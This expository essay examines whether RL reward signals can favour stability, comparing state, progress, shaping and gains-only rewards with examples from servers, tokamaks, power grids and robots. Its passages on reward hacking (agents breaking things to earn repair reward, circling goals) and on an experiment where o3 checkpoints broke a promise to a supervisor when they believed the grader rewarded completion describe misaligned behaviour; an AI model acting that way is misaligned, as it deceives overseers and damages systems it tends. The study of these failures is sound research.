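# Whether reward signals for AI systems can value stability and absence of disturbance, not only progress

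## What a reward signal is and what it could mean to value stability

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and, more recently, language models that write code. In most such cases the reward marks progress, such as winning a game or passing a test. But much useful work consists of keeping something as it is, and a caretaker or a night nurse may do a whole shift well by watching and leaving things alone. Whether a numerical reward can train an agent to work like that is partly a question for engineers and partly one for philosophers, who have disagreed since antiquity about whether calm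 and preservation are goods in themselves or whether only activity and progress are.

An agent might look after a web server. It could be an agentic LLM, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a large language model together with a "harness", the code that calls the model in a loop and carries out its commands. The agent can read logs, restart processes and edit configuration files. If the server responds promptly, the disks have room and nobody has complained, what number should the agent receive as its reward?

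If a designer gives a point for every repair, an agent earns nothing on a day when nothing needs repair, and over many such days training will favour agents that find something to repair. Giving a point for every healthy minute seems better because the agent would earn 1,440 points for that day, but an agent that spent the day needlessly rewriting configuration files would earn just as many if it happened to break nothing.

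### States, returns and values

Jensen (2023) sets out the standard vocabulary in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. At each step the agent is in a state, which for the server might comprise its load, error count and free disk space. The agent takes an action according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. Most of the theory makes the Markov assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Under this assumption, a designer can reward the agent for keeping the server "as it was this morning" only if the state includes some record of the morning.

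Jensen's teaching example is a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent receives −100 for walking off the cliff, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 in any other square. The −1 is a common way to make the agent hurry, which suits a task with a goal to reach. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount at every step does not change which policy is best. But if the agent can end the episode, for example by closing the ticket or shutting itself down, a constant penalty for uneventful time makes ending it more attractive.

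Training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each later reward count for less than the one before. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Suppose the server earns 1 point per minute while healthy and nothing ever goes wrong. The value of the healthy state is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

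Jensen gives three readings of γ: the agent may care more about the near future, the task may have a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, or γ may only be a tool for making learning less noisy. Under any of these readings, the choice of γ affects the incentive to do maintenance. With γ at 0.9 and steps of a minute, a point lost an hour from now counts for about 0.002 of a point today, so an agent has almost no incentive to prevent an outage an hour away. With γ at 0.999, the same point counts for about 0.94. Setting γ to exactly 1 does not help in a task that never ends, because the totals then grow without limit and can't be used to distinguish a good caretaker from a mediocre one.

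### Why a steady state yields no learning signal

An agent does not know the values of states at the start. It has to estimate them, and the classical way of doing so is temporal difference learning. After each step the algorithm compares its estimate for the state it was in with what it has since found out:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new state. The quantity δ is the temporal difference error. If it is positive, things went better than the estimate implied and the algorithm raises V(s); if it is negative, the algorithm lowers it.

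For the healthy server, with γ at 0.9 and an initial estimate of 0, the first error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the algorithm moves its estimate by half of each error, the error shrinks by 5% a step, to 0.95, then about 0.90, and to less than 0.01 after a hundred steps. The estimate settles at 10, where the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The error disappears because the estimate is now correct, but the agent still receives its point every minute and the state still has a value of 10.

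Real servers are noisier than this, so for them the claim holds only on average. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) separates the average error in a given state, which is zero when the estimates are exactly right, from the scatter of individual errors around that average, which remains even then. A busy minute will still produce a small negative error and a quiet minute a small positive one, but these cancel out.

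Dopamine cells show the same pattern. *Predicting the future with a scale-invariant temporal memory for the past* (2021) recounts that these cells fire when an animal receives an unexpected reward, but no longer fire when the reward arrives once a neutral signal reliably predicts it. The animal still receives as much reward as before. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the prediction error turns negative.

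It would be natural to conclude that reinforcement learning has a built-in bias towards progress, since its learning signal dies away whenever things merely stay good. This confuses the signal that adjusts the estimates with the quantity that the agent is to collect. Nor does the error measure improvement. Suppose that the server crashes without warning, earns nothing for one minute, and that the agent then repairs it, as it has learned to do. The down state has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The crash produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9. The repair, which is the one plain improvement in the story, produces 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, because the agent's estimates already included it. (Proposals to define happiness as temporal difference error inherit this oddity.)

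Many algorithms use the temporal difference error to adjust the policy as well as the value estimates. When the error is zero, the policy doesn't change, which is good if the policy is good. But if the agent has picked up a harmless habit of restarting things, a steady stream of rewards it already expects will not correct that habit.

### Four things a reward might favour

Designers who set out to reward "stability" may mean quite different things by it. One is a good state that lasts, which the point per healthy minute rewards directly. This is a state reward, meaning that it depends on how good the current state is, and the agent keeps receiving it for as long as the state stays good.

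The usual alternative to rewarding stability is rewarding improvement. A progress reward depends on how much the state has improved since the previous step, so it adds up to nothing on a day when the server starts and ends in good condition. Designers like such rewards because they give the learner frequent guidance, but the learner can end up pursuing the rewards instead of the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites an agent that was rewarded for hitting intermediate targets and learned to circle its goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without finishing.

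A healthy server is usually predictable, so predictability is easily mistaken for the lasting good state. But an unplugged server is also predictable, and a reward for predictability will favour the unplugged server unless another term in the reward rules it out.

Finally, a designer may want the agent not to disturb things. This goal concerns the agent's own effect on events. If the server is failing through no fault of the agent, an agent that merely avoids disturbance will let it fail, whereas one rewarded for a lasting good state will step in. But if the owner decides to move the whole system to new machines, an agent trained to keep the present state going might well obstruct the move, which would itself be a disturbance. To reward non-disturbance, a designer needs a comparison with something other than the present state, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing. A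 reward of one point per healthy minute includes no such comparison.

### Three senses of valuing stability

In the weakest sense of "value", a reward signal values stability if someone can write a reward function that gives stable outcomes more reward than the alternatives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports a 2023 proof by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward consistent with a given preference exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. Completeness and transitivity require that the preference rank all options without cycles. Independence and continuity concern gambles between options, and temporal γ-indifference concerns how the preference treats an outcome delayed by one step.

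A reward of a point per healthy minute already represents a preference for more healthy time, suitably discounted. But no ordinary reward can exactly represent the preference of an owner who wants a faster server but will not accept any added chance of an outage, however tiny, for any gain in speed. That preference violates continuity, which requires that some small enough risk be worth taking. A very large penalty for outages may still come close enough in practice. Rewards can therefore express a wide class of preferences for stability, and the exceptions come from absolute demands rather than from anything specific to stability.

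In a stronger sense, a reward values stability if training on it produces behaviour that maintains stability. This can fail even when the reward is faultless. In one of his simulations, Jensen trained an agent that always took the action it currently estimated to be best. It ended with accurate estimates for the squares near its usual path and poor ones for squares it rarely or never visited. A caretaker agent is more exposed to this problem than most. The better it maintains the server, the less often it encounters failures, so its estimates for those states may still be poor when it needs them.

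The strongest sense concerns the agent itself, and it contains two claims that people tend to confuse. One is that the trained agent cares about the server's health, meaning that it would pursue it even without a reward. The other is that the server's health is good for the agent. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* gives the example of a bacterium, which keeps its acidity and internal pressure within limits in order to live long enough to replicate. A bacterium that fails to do this dies. Nothing comparable happens to software when the server it minds goes down, unless somebody has arranged that it should. One can therefore accept that an agent cares about a steady state, in the functional sense, and still doubt that it has any stake in it.

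### Whether a trained agent aims at its reward

Suppose that the server agent was trained with a reward of one point per healthy minute and now performs superbly. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is a mistake to think such an agent is after points, as the textbook phrase "to maximize a numerical reward signal" suggests. He described reward as a tool that works on the agent from outside and "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When a person puts trash in a bin and is rewarded, the reward strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person already had such thoughts and they helped to produce the act.

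Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The server agent would be one if it preferred a falsified health report to a healthy server. Turner expects that trained agents will mostly not be reward optimisers, and he responds to two arguments that they will be.

The theorems that guarantee certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return assume very thorough exploration. If they applied, an agent would eventually discover the falsified report. But an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself (or, in our case, wipe the disks), so nobody trains capable agents in the real world that way. The other argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so must select for agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as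 strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

He also concludes from this that a reward function is not a statement of how good outcomes are. If he is right, a designer who gives points for healthy minutes is setting up a schedule of reinforcement, not telling the agent that health is good. The designer then has to ask which habits that schedule will reinforce on a quiet day.

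The main reply is that much of this is true of the training algorithm but does not settle what the trained agent does. An answer in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates this with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps pulling left, because it has only acquired a habit. A network trained with a memory and the history of its own rewards pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap, say five, and then switches, although its weights have not changed. The training algorithm only reinforced what had worked, but it produced a policy that tracks reward and changes its behavior to get it.

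The example shows that an algorithm that only reinforces can still produce something that pursues reward. However, it depends on training that included such swaps and on a network that could see its rewards. A server agent that does a narrow, steady job and can't see its own score is closer to the network with the habit. Turner restricted his argument to algorithms that learn without planning ahead, and said that he had not analysed language models that first go through ordinary pretraining. That is now a large gap, because such models have read a great deal about rewards and graders before they receive their first reward. They may well already have the thoughts that his account requires to be present beforehand.

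Good performance cannot show what motivates an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that different motivations can earn the same maximal reward. An agent that keeps a server running well may be seeking reward, pursuing a distant goal that surviving training helps it reach, or following a patchwork of local habits and aims that together cover all the training cases. The paper adds that when the reward is flawed, the motivation the developer intended earns less than the maximum, and training pushes against it.

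*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since separated some of them experimentally. The researchers used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, which taught one copy that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. They then set a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

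The difference grew during training, as one would expect if reinforcement had strengthened attention to the grader. This is not quite what Turner denied, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their evidence on the trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, even this weaker property is a problem for stability. A server agent that had it would leave a healthy machine alone while it believed that its grader approved of restraint, but might start to meddle if it came to believe that the grader counted repairs.

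## Rewarding a good state compared with rewarding improvement

Whether rewarding repairs encourages an agent to meddle depends on how its score changes when something breaks. To show this, let D be the distance between the present state and the desired one, and D′ the distance one step later. For the web server, D could be the number of services that are down, so a healthy server has D = 0.

Suppose four services are down at the start and γ is 0.9. Under the policy "fix and hold", the agent restarts all four in its first step and then leaves the server alone. Under "alternate", it restarts all four in one step, takes them down in the next, and repeats this forever. Under "never fix", it does nothing. The table gives each policy's return under four rewards.

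| Reward for one step | Fix and hold | Alternate | Never fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reward: −D′ | 0 | −18.95 | −40 |
| Progress reward: D − D′ | 4 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping: D − γD′ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gains only: D − D′ if positive, otherwise 0 | 4 | 21.05 | 0 |

The state reward subtracts a penalty for every service that is down after the step. The progress reward adds an amount for each service restored and subtracts the same amount for each one lost. It ranks the three policies in the same order as the state reward. Potential-based shaping differs from the progress reward only by a factor of γ, but it gives every policy the same total. The gains-only reward has no penalty for lost services, so the agent that repeatedly breaks the server receives five times as much reward as the one that fixes it permanently.

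### Why a progress reward can favour a steady state

Write D₀ for the distance at the start, D₁ for the distance after one step, and so on. The return under the progress reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every distance after D₀ occurs twice, once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. D₁ comes in with a factor of −1 and then with a factor of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ comes in with −γ and then γ², which leaves −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

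return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This is a telescoping sum. The result holds for any policy, provided that D cannot grow without limit. The agent cannot influence D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the sum in the second bracket. The state reward penalises that same sum. The figures in the table match this result, since 4 − 0.1 × 18.95 is 2.11 and 4 − 0.1 × 40 is 0.

A discounted reward for improvement that also penalizes losses gives an agent no reason to disturb a state it cannot improve. On a day that begins with a healthy server, D₀ is 0 and the highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets by keeping the server healthy. If it knocks out four services and restores them one step later, it loses 4 and gains only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

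Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved this result as part of a theory of animal motivation. Their D is the drive, the distance of internal variables such as temperature and glucose from their setpoints, and the reward of a meal is the amount by which it reduces the drive. They considered all paths from a given internal state to the setpoint and compared two totals for each path: the sum of discounted rewards (SDR) and the sum of discounted deviations (SDD). Regrouping the terms as above gives

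SDR = D₀ + (γ − 1) × SDD

D₀ is the same for every path and γ − 1 is negative, so the path with the largest SDR also has the smallest SDD. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and maintaining physiological stability are equivalent aims.

They illustrate this with an hour's walk in the hills, from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, in which height stands for drive. The walker wants to keep the sum of the heights along the route low, giving more weight to heights that come sooner. The best route goes straight down, stays at the bottom for as long as possible and climbs again only to reach the pick-up point. The same route is also best if each step down is rewarded, each step up is punished and later steps are discounted.

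The theory also predicts that an animal that can have two outcomes, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it by the same amount, should take the helpful one first. With γ at 0.9, going from a drive of 4 to 0 and back gives a total reward of 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, while going from 4 to 8 and back gives −4 + 3.6 = −0.4.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

With γ equal to 1, the intermediate terms cancel, and the return after T steps is D₀ − D_T. An agent that leaves the server broken all night and repairs it just before the morning inspection then earns as much as one that repairs it at once. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals must discount future rewards to remain stable. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) repeat in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the optimality result requires discounting.

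This is true of the progress reward, but not a general truth about stability. In the hill walk, the sum of the changes in height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Keramati and Gutkin say this of the summed height without discounting, but the heights themselves add up to more on a ridge than in a valley, with or without discounting. A state reward therefore still favours the good state when γ is 1, as long as the number of steps is fixed. Over twenty steps, fix and hold scores 0 and never fix scores −80.

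The proof also covers only paths that end at the setpoint. If an episode stops after T steps in some other state, the formula gains another term, −γᵀD_T, and the final state counts for more than it does under the state reward. In short episodes this can reverse the ranking. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and γ is 0.99. Under the improvement reward, an agent that leaves four services down for nine steps and restarts them in the tenth earns 3.65. An agent that restarts them at once and keeps them running until all four fail in the tenth step earns only 0.35. Under the state reward, the first agent scores −34.6 and the second −3.65.

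For tasks with no natural end, designers sometimes use the average reward per step over a long run instead of the discounted return. The average progress reward over T steps is (D₀ − D_T)/T. If D has an upper limit, this approaches 0 as T grows, whatever the agent does. Fix and hold, alternate and never fix therefore all average 0, so maximizing the average doesn't favor any of them. The state reward still distinguishes them, with averages of 0, −2 and −4.

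Even with discounting and no fixed end, the equivalence assumes that the reward measures only D. Suppose a standby machine keeps the server healthy but incurs a penalty of c points a step, and that without it all four services stay down. Under the state reward, the machine avoids a loss of 4 points a step, so it is worth having if c is below 4. Under the progress reward, it gains 4 points once, while the penalty totals 10c when γ is 0.9, so it is worth having only if c is below 0.4. When γ is 0.99, the limit falls to 0.04. A progress reward does favour the steady state, but other terms in the reward can easily outweigh it, especially when the agent is far-sighted.

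A designer can correct for this by multiplying the progress reward by 1/(1 − γ). Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) multiplied the progress reward by 100 in one experiment with simulated agents that had to regulate their energy. A factor of 100 would be the exact correction if γ were 0.99.

Discounting can cause problems for a state reward too. In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška trained a controller to swing a one-jointed robot arm from hanging down to horizontal and keep it there. The reward was minus the squared distance from the target angle, with a further penalty on squared speed. The arm moved quickly towards the target but then stayed slightly off it. Squaring gave the large early errors so much weight that roughly the first ten of a hundred steps made up more than 90% of the total penalty, and because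 of discounting, the small lasting error could never add up to as much. Replacing the squares with absolute values cut the mean lasting error from 0.1416 to 0.0452. Square roots, which give small errors still more weight, made learning unstable and raised the error to 0.2492. By the telescoping formula, a progress reward computed from the same squares would rank the policies in the same way and so would have the same problem.

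### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy alone

Often a designer already has a reward that defines the task, such as a single payment on reaching a goal, and wants to add guidance along the way without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this. One chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function of the state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

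to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. (Some authors call any change to the reward "reward shaping", as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, but the guarantee applies only to this form.) If Φ is −D, then F is D − γD′, as in the table.

The extra γ makes every distance except D₀ cancel. D₁ is multiplied by −γ at the end of the first step and by +γ at the start of the next, and later distances cancel in the same way. An agent that never fixes the server receives 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 at every step, which adds up to 4 with discounting, the same total that the other policies earn.

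*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the proof. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return available to an agent that takes action a in state s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the same equation for the task with F added, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action in each state is unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other bonus on transitions is certain to preserve the best policies if the designer can assume nothing about how the environment works or gives rewards.

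It follows that shaping cannot create a preference for stability. A designer might give calm states a high potential in the hope of training a calm agent, but if the original reward pays for activity, the best policy will be as active as before. The relation to the progress reward is simple:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

A progress reward is thus a shaping reward plus a state reward scaled down by 1 − γ. The shaping part adds the same total for every policy, so the preference for staying in the good state comes entirely from the small state reward.

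Whether that part is welcome depends on the task. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) train robots to carry out precise manipulation tasks, and they regard it as a fault because a robot may settle in a state that scores highly for progress instead of finishing the job. They call this a "semantic trap" and use potential-based shaping to avoid it. With this reward and a single human demonstration of a new task, they raised a robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about an hour of practice. A caretaker's job, by contrast, is to stay in a state that scores highly. *Tev* (2026), which describes progress rewards for language model agents, deliberately gives up the guarantee for another reason, so that an attempt that gets part of the way scores higher than one that gets nowhere.

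Shaping can still make learning faster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora that shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting the learner with Φ as its initial value estimate. How much this helps depends on how good that estimate is. In their experiments, an agent with a limited view had to cross a small grid through a gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the length of the shortest safe route sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training.

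Shaping can make lava attractive because the theorem requires the potential to be zero in any state that ends the episode, including both the goal and the lava. If Φ is negative everywhere else, stepping into the lava raises it to zero and earns an immediate bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that, halfway along, this bonus is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping total for the whole episode is the same either way, so stepping into the lava is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn may still be drawn to it. A caretaker agent that could end its episode by shutting down the broken server would get a bonus of 4 in the same way.

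The guarantee also depends on discounting the rewards with the same γ that appears in F. If a learner maximized the average shaping reward per step while F still contained a γ of 0.9, fix and hold would average 0, alternate 0.2 and never fix 0.4, so the idle agent would score highest. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the same effect in their grid, where an agent receives a small positive bonus at each step even if it stands still, and the bonus grows with its distance from the goal.

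For a similar reason, an agent can earn shaping reward by returning to the state it started in. If four services are down, an agent that restores them and then knocks them out again earns 4 − 0.9 × 3.6 = 0.76, the same as it would have earned by doing nothing for two steps. *A Unified Framework* therefore claims only that no cycle is profitable relative to the original objective.

### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

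In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away.

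Klassen gives a small example of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of positions toward a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point for each step before the goal. To encourage it, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can collect more than 100 points by repeating this and never reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position, a step back loses an extra 3 points, and going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the bonus.

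Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove more generally that, under a gains-only bonus, a round trip earns half the total size of all the rises and falls in potential along the way, before discounting. In their grid, shuttling forever between two neighbouring squares would be worth about 2.0 after discounting, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. They trained agents with this kind of bonus in 20 runs, and no agent learned the task. One would expect this if shuttling had become attractive, although agents can also fail to learn for other reasons.

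A server agent that earns a point for every fault it clears has the same kind of reward as the bicycle, but it earns more reward by doing damage, while the bicycle only wasted time. Repeatedly breaking and fixing the server earns 4 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.81² × 4 + …, which comes to 21.05, compared with 4 for fixing it and leaving it alone.

Charging for some of the losses may not be enough. Suppose that each repaired service earns 1 point and each broken one costs k points. At a healthy server, breaking four services costs 4k now, and repairing them in the next step earns 4 points, which are worth 4γ today. The damage pays whenever k is less than γ. With γ at 0.9 the designer has to charge at least 90% of what a repair earns, and with γ at 0.999 at least 99.9%. Undetected damage lowers k in effect: if the monitoring credits every repair but misses one in twenty of the breakages the agent causes,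 the average charge is 95% of the full amount. That is sufficient at a γ of 0.9 but not at 0.999. A high γ, which an agent needs if it is to prevent distant outages, therefore also makes it more sensitive to gaps in the accounts. (If a repair takes several steps, the agent has to wait longer for its payment, and the requirement is less strict.)

Another remedy is to reward each achievement only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate through repetition, though it can still change which course of action is best. It considers bonuses that recur at every step more of a problem in tasks that end, because they can favour prolonging the task. For the server, a single reward of 4 for the first full repair would remove the gain from sabotage. But "fix and hold" and "alternate" would then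 earn the same return, leaving no reason to keep the server healthy afterwards.

The rewards in that study could also include penalties for stagnation. These make sense for a learner stuck on the way to a goal, but on a healthy server the desired result is no change. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 1 to the progress reward for every step in which D does not change. Fix and hold then earns 4 − 9 = −5, never fix earns −10, and alternate still earns 2.11. With any penalty above about 0.21 a step, repeatedly breaking and repairing the server earns more than leaving it healthy, even though the progress reward subtracts the full amount of every loss.

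## Control tasks and goals that must hold at all times

Keeping something steady is one of the oldest jobs that engineers have given to machines. Control engineers call it regulation: a controller watches a quantity, such as the temperature of a room or the height of an aircraft, and acts to keep it near a target. The standard objective charges at every step for the deviation x from the target and for the effort u that the controller spends:

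cost = qx² + ru²

The weights q and r set how much deviation and effort matter. If the system responds in proportion to what the controller does, the best policy is to correct in proportion to the deviation, u = −Kx, and so to do nothing at the target. Engineers call this controller the linear quadratic regulator. Suppose a deviation grows by 20% a step if left alone, so that x′ = 1.2x + u, and that q and r are both 1. The best K is then about 0.79, which leaves 41% of the deviation after each step. If r is 100 instead, the best K falls to 0.38 and 82% remains.

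A point per healthy minute gave the server agent no reason to stop rewriting configuration files, provided that nothing broke. An effort term does. But it charges for the agent's exertion and not for the consequences, and deleting a database takes only one command. (Impact penalties try to measure the consequences.)

Pole balancing is the classic exercise in learning to regulate. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In a widely used version, the agent earns 1 point for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track, for up to 500 steps. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that fails after T steps has a return of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the return is 86.6 for 200 steps and 99.3 for 500. Older versions gave no reward for balancing and deducted a point for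 the fall, so the return was −γᵀ. The two rewards rank all policies the same way as long as γ is below 1.

A quadratic cost needs more care because, like a constant penalty per step, it can make it better for the agent to end the episode early. An agent that balances shakily for 250 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each loses 25 points, while one that falls within ten steps with a penalty of 1 each loses only 10. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) found a related problem when scoring pole-balancing agents by their average quadratic cost per step. Under strong disturbances, one algorithm outscored the others in some tests because it failed sooner. She attributed this to averaging over fewer steps. Designers can prevent this by adding a penalty for ending in failure.

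### Fusion plasmas and power grids

Some of the best-documented applications come from fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so a controller has to continually adjust the currents in the magnetic coils.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to command all 19 control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Their reward scored the plasma's position, current and shape against targets at every step and penalised undesired final states. On the real machine, without further tuning, the network controlled the plasma's outline with a typical error of 0.75 cm for 0.9 seconds. In another experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

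Small, lasting errors remained a weakness. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, then tested the new controllers on TCV. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) worked on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. They used a reward of 1 for the target shape, falling towards 0 as the plasma departed from it. One controller held a plasma for 3 seconds, longer than in its training. The plasma's centre stayed in place, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall under more heating than in the reference case. Later controllers kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm.

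Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a pure progress reward rather than a state reward. It was the plasma's previous distance from the midplane minus its present distance. The learned controller kept the plasma's height stable during its allotted part of more than ten discharges. In seven of them, the researchers compared 100 milliseconds under the usual controller with the next 100 under the learned one. Both typically had average errors of 1 to 5 mm, and the learned controller used less coil voltage every time, although its reward had no effort term. Control got worse once the plasma current began to fall, so the evidence covers only short periods of fairly constant conditions. Within those limits, it supports the algebraic argument that a progress reward can train an agent to hold still.

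The same work illustrates why a regulator can settle slightly off target. If a plasma needs a constant push to stay in place, a controller that acts only in proportion to the deviation can supply that push only while some deviation remains. The usual fix is an integral term, a running total of past errors that keeps growing until the offset is gone. In simulation, adding one to the learned controller cut its time-weighted error by 78%.

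*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) described a learned flight controller for balloons that drift on the wind. Loon, the company that flew the balloons, wrote in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this was, to its knowledge, the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

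Power grids allow a direct comparison with doing nothing. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, an agent reconnects lines at substations to prevent overloads and blackouts. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the do-nothing agent is a frequent baseline and scores 0 by definition. It is easy to beat, surviving a median of 229 steps compared with 1,232 for the best agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), and coming last in every environment in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). Recent work such as *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still reports the number of steps survived.

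Doing nothing fails here because demand and generation keep changing, so a steady supply requires intervention. Agents can still do worse than nothing, and the scale goes down to −100 for those that do. Many designers let their agents act only when a line comes close to its capacity, say 90 or 95%, so much of the agents' restraint comes from a rule outside the reward.

### Survival bonuses and robots that stand still

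Simulated walking robots are usually rewarded for moving forward and given a bonus for each time step they stay upright. The bonus helps early in training, when a robot that falls immediately learns little about walking. But Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht reported in 2018 that their training method often produced robots that stood in place for a thousand time steps, earning the bonus without walking.

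Suppose the bonus is 1 point a step, walking earns 1 point more, and γ is 0.99. Standing still forever earns a discounted total of 100 points. A robot that has a 2% chance of falling at each step, after which it earns nothing, averages only 67 by walking. A robot that has practised until the chance is 0.5% averages 134. Walking is therefore the best policy in the long run, but a robot that is still bad at it earns less by walking than by standing still, so it may never get the practice it needs.

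Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. Without it, standing earns 0 and clumsy walking earns 34. Another common design rewards the robot for matching a commanded speed. The robot earns little by standing when told to walk, but standing still is correct when the commanded speed is zero.

Plasma controllers can get stuck in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026), the simulated plasma starts out small and resting against the inner wall. The controller has to enlarge it and then detach it from the wall, a risky change that comes after a few hundred steps. A controller that never tries is "rewarded comfortably" for holding the safe plasma. The designers therefore added 1 point for every step after the change to a tracking score between 0 and 1. Suppose the tracking score were 0.8 both before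 and after the change, and a failed attempt ended the episode. Over a long episode with their γ of 0.99, an attempt would never increase the expected discounted reward without the extra point. With the extra point, it would do so whenever the chance of success was above about 44%.

The trained controller detached the plasma in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios, and in 58% the plasma was still detached at the end of the episode. As a side effect, the large bonus made the other targets matter less around the moment of change. The controller stretched the plasma well beyond the requested shape, perhaps because this made the transition smoother, as the designers suggest.

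### Maintenance goals, safety and liveness

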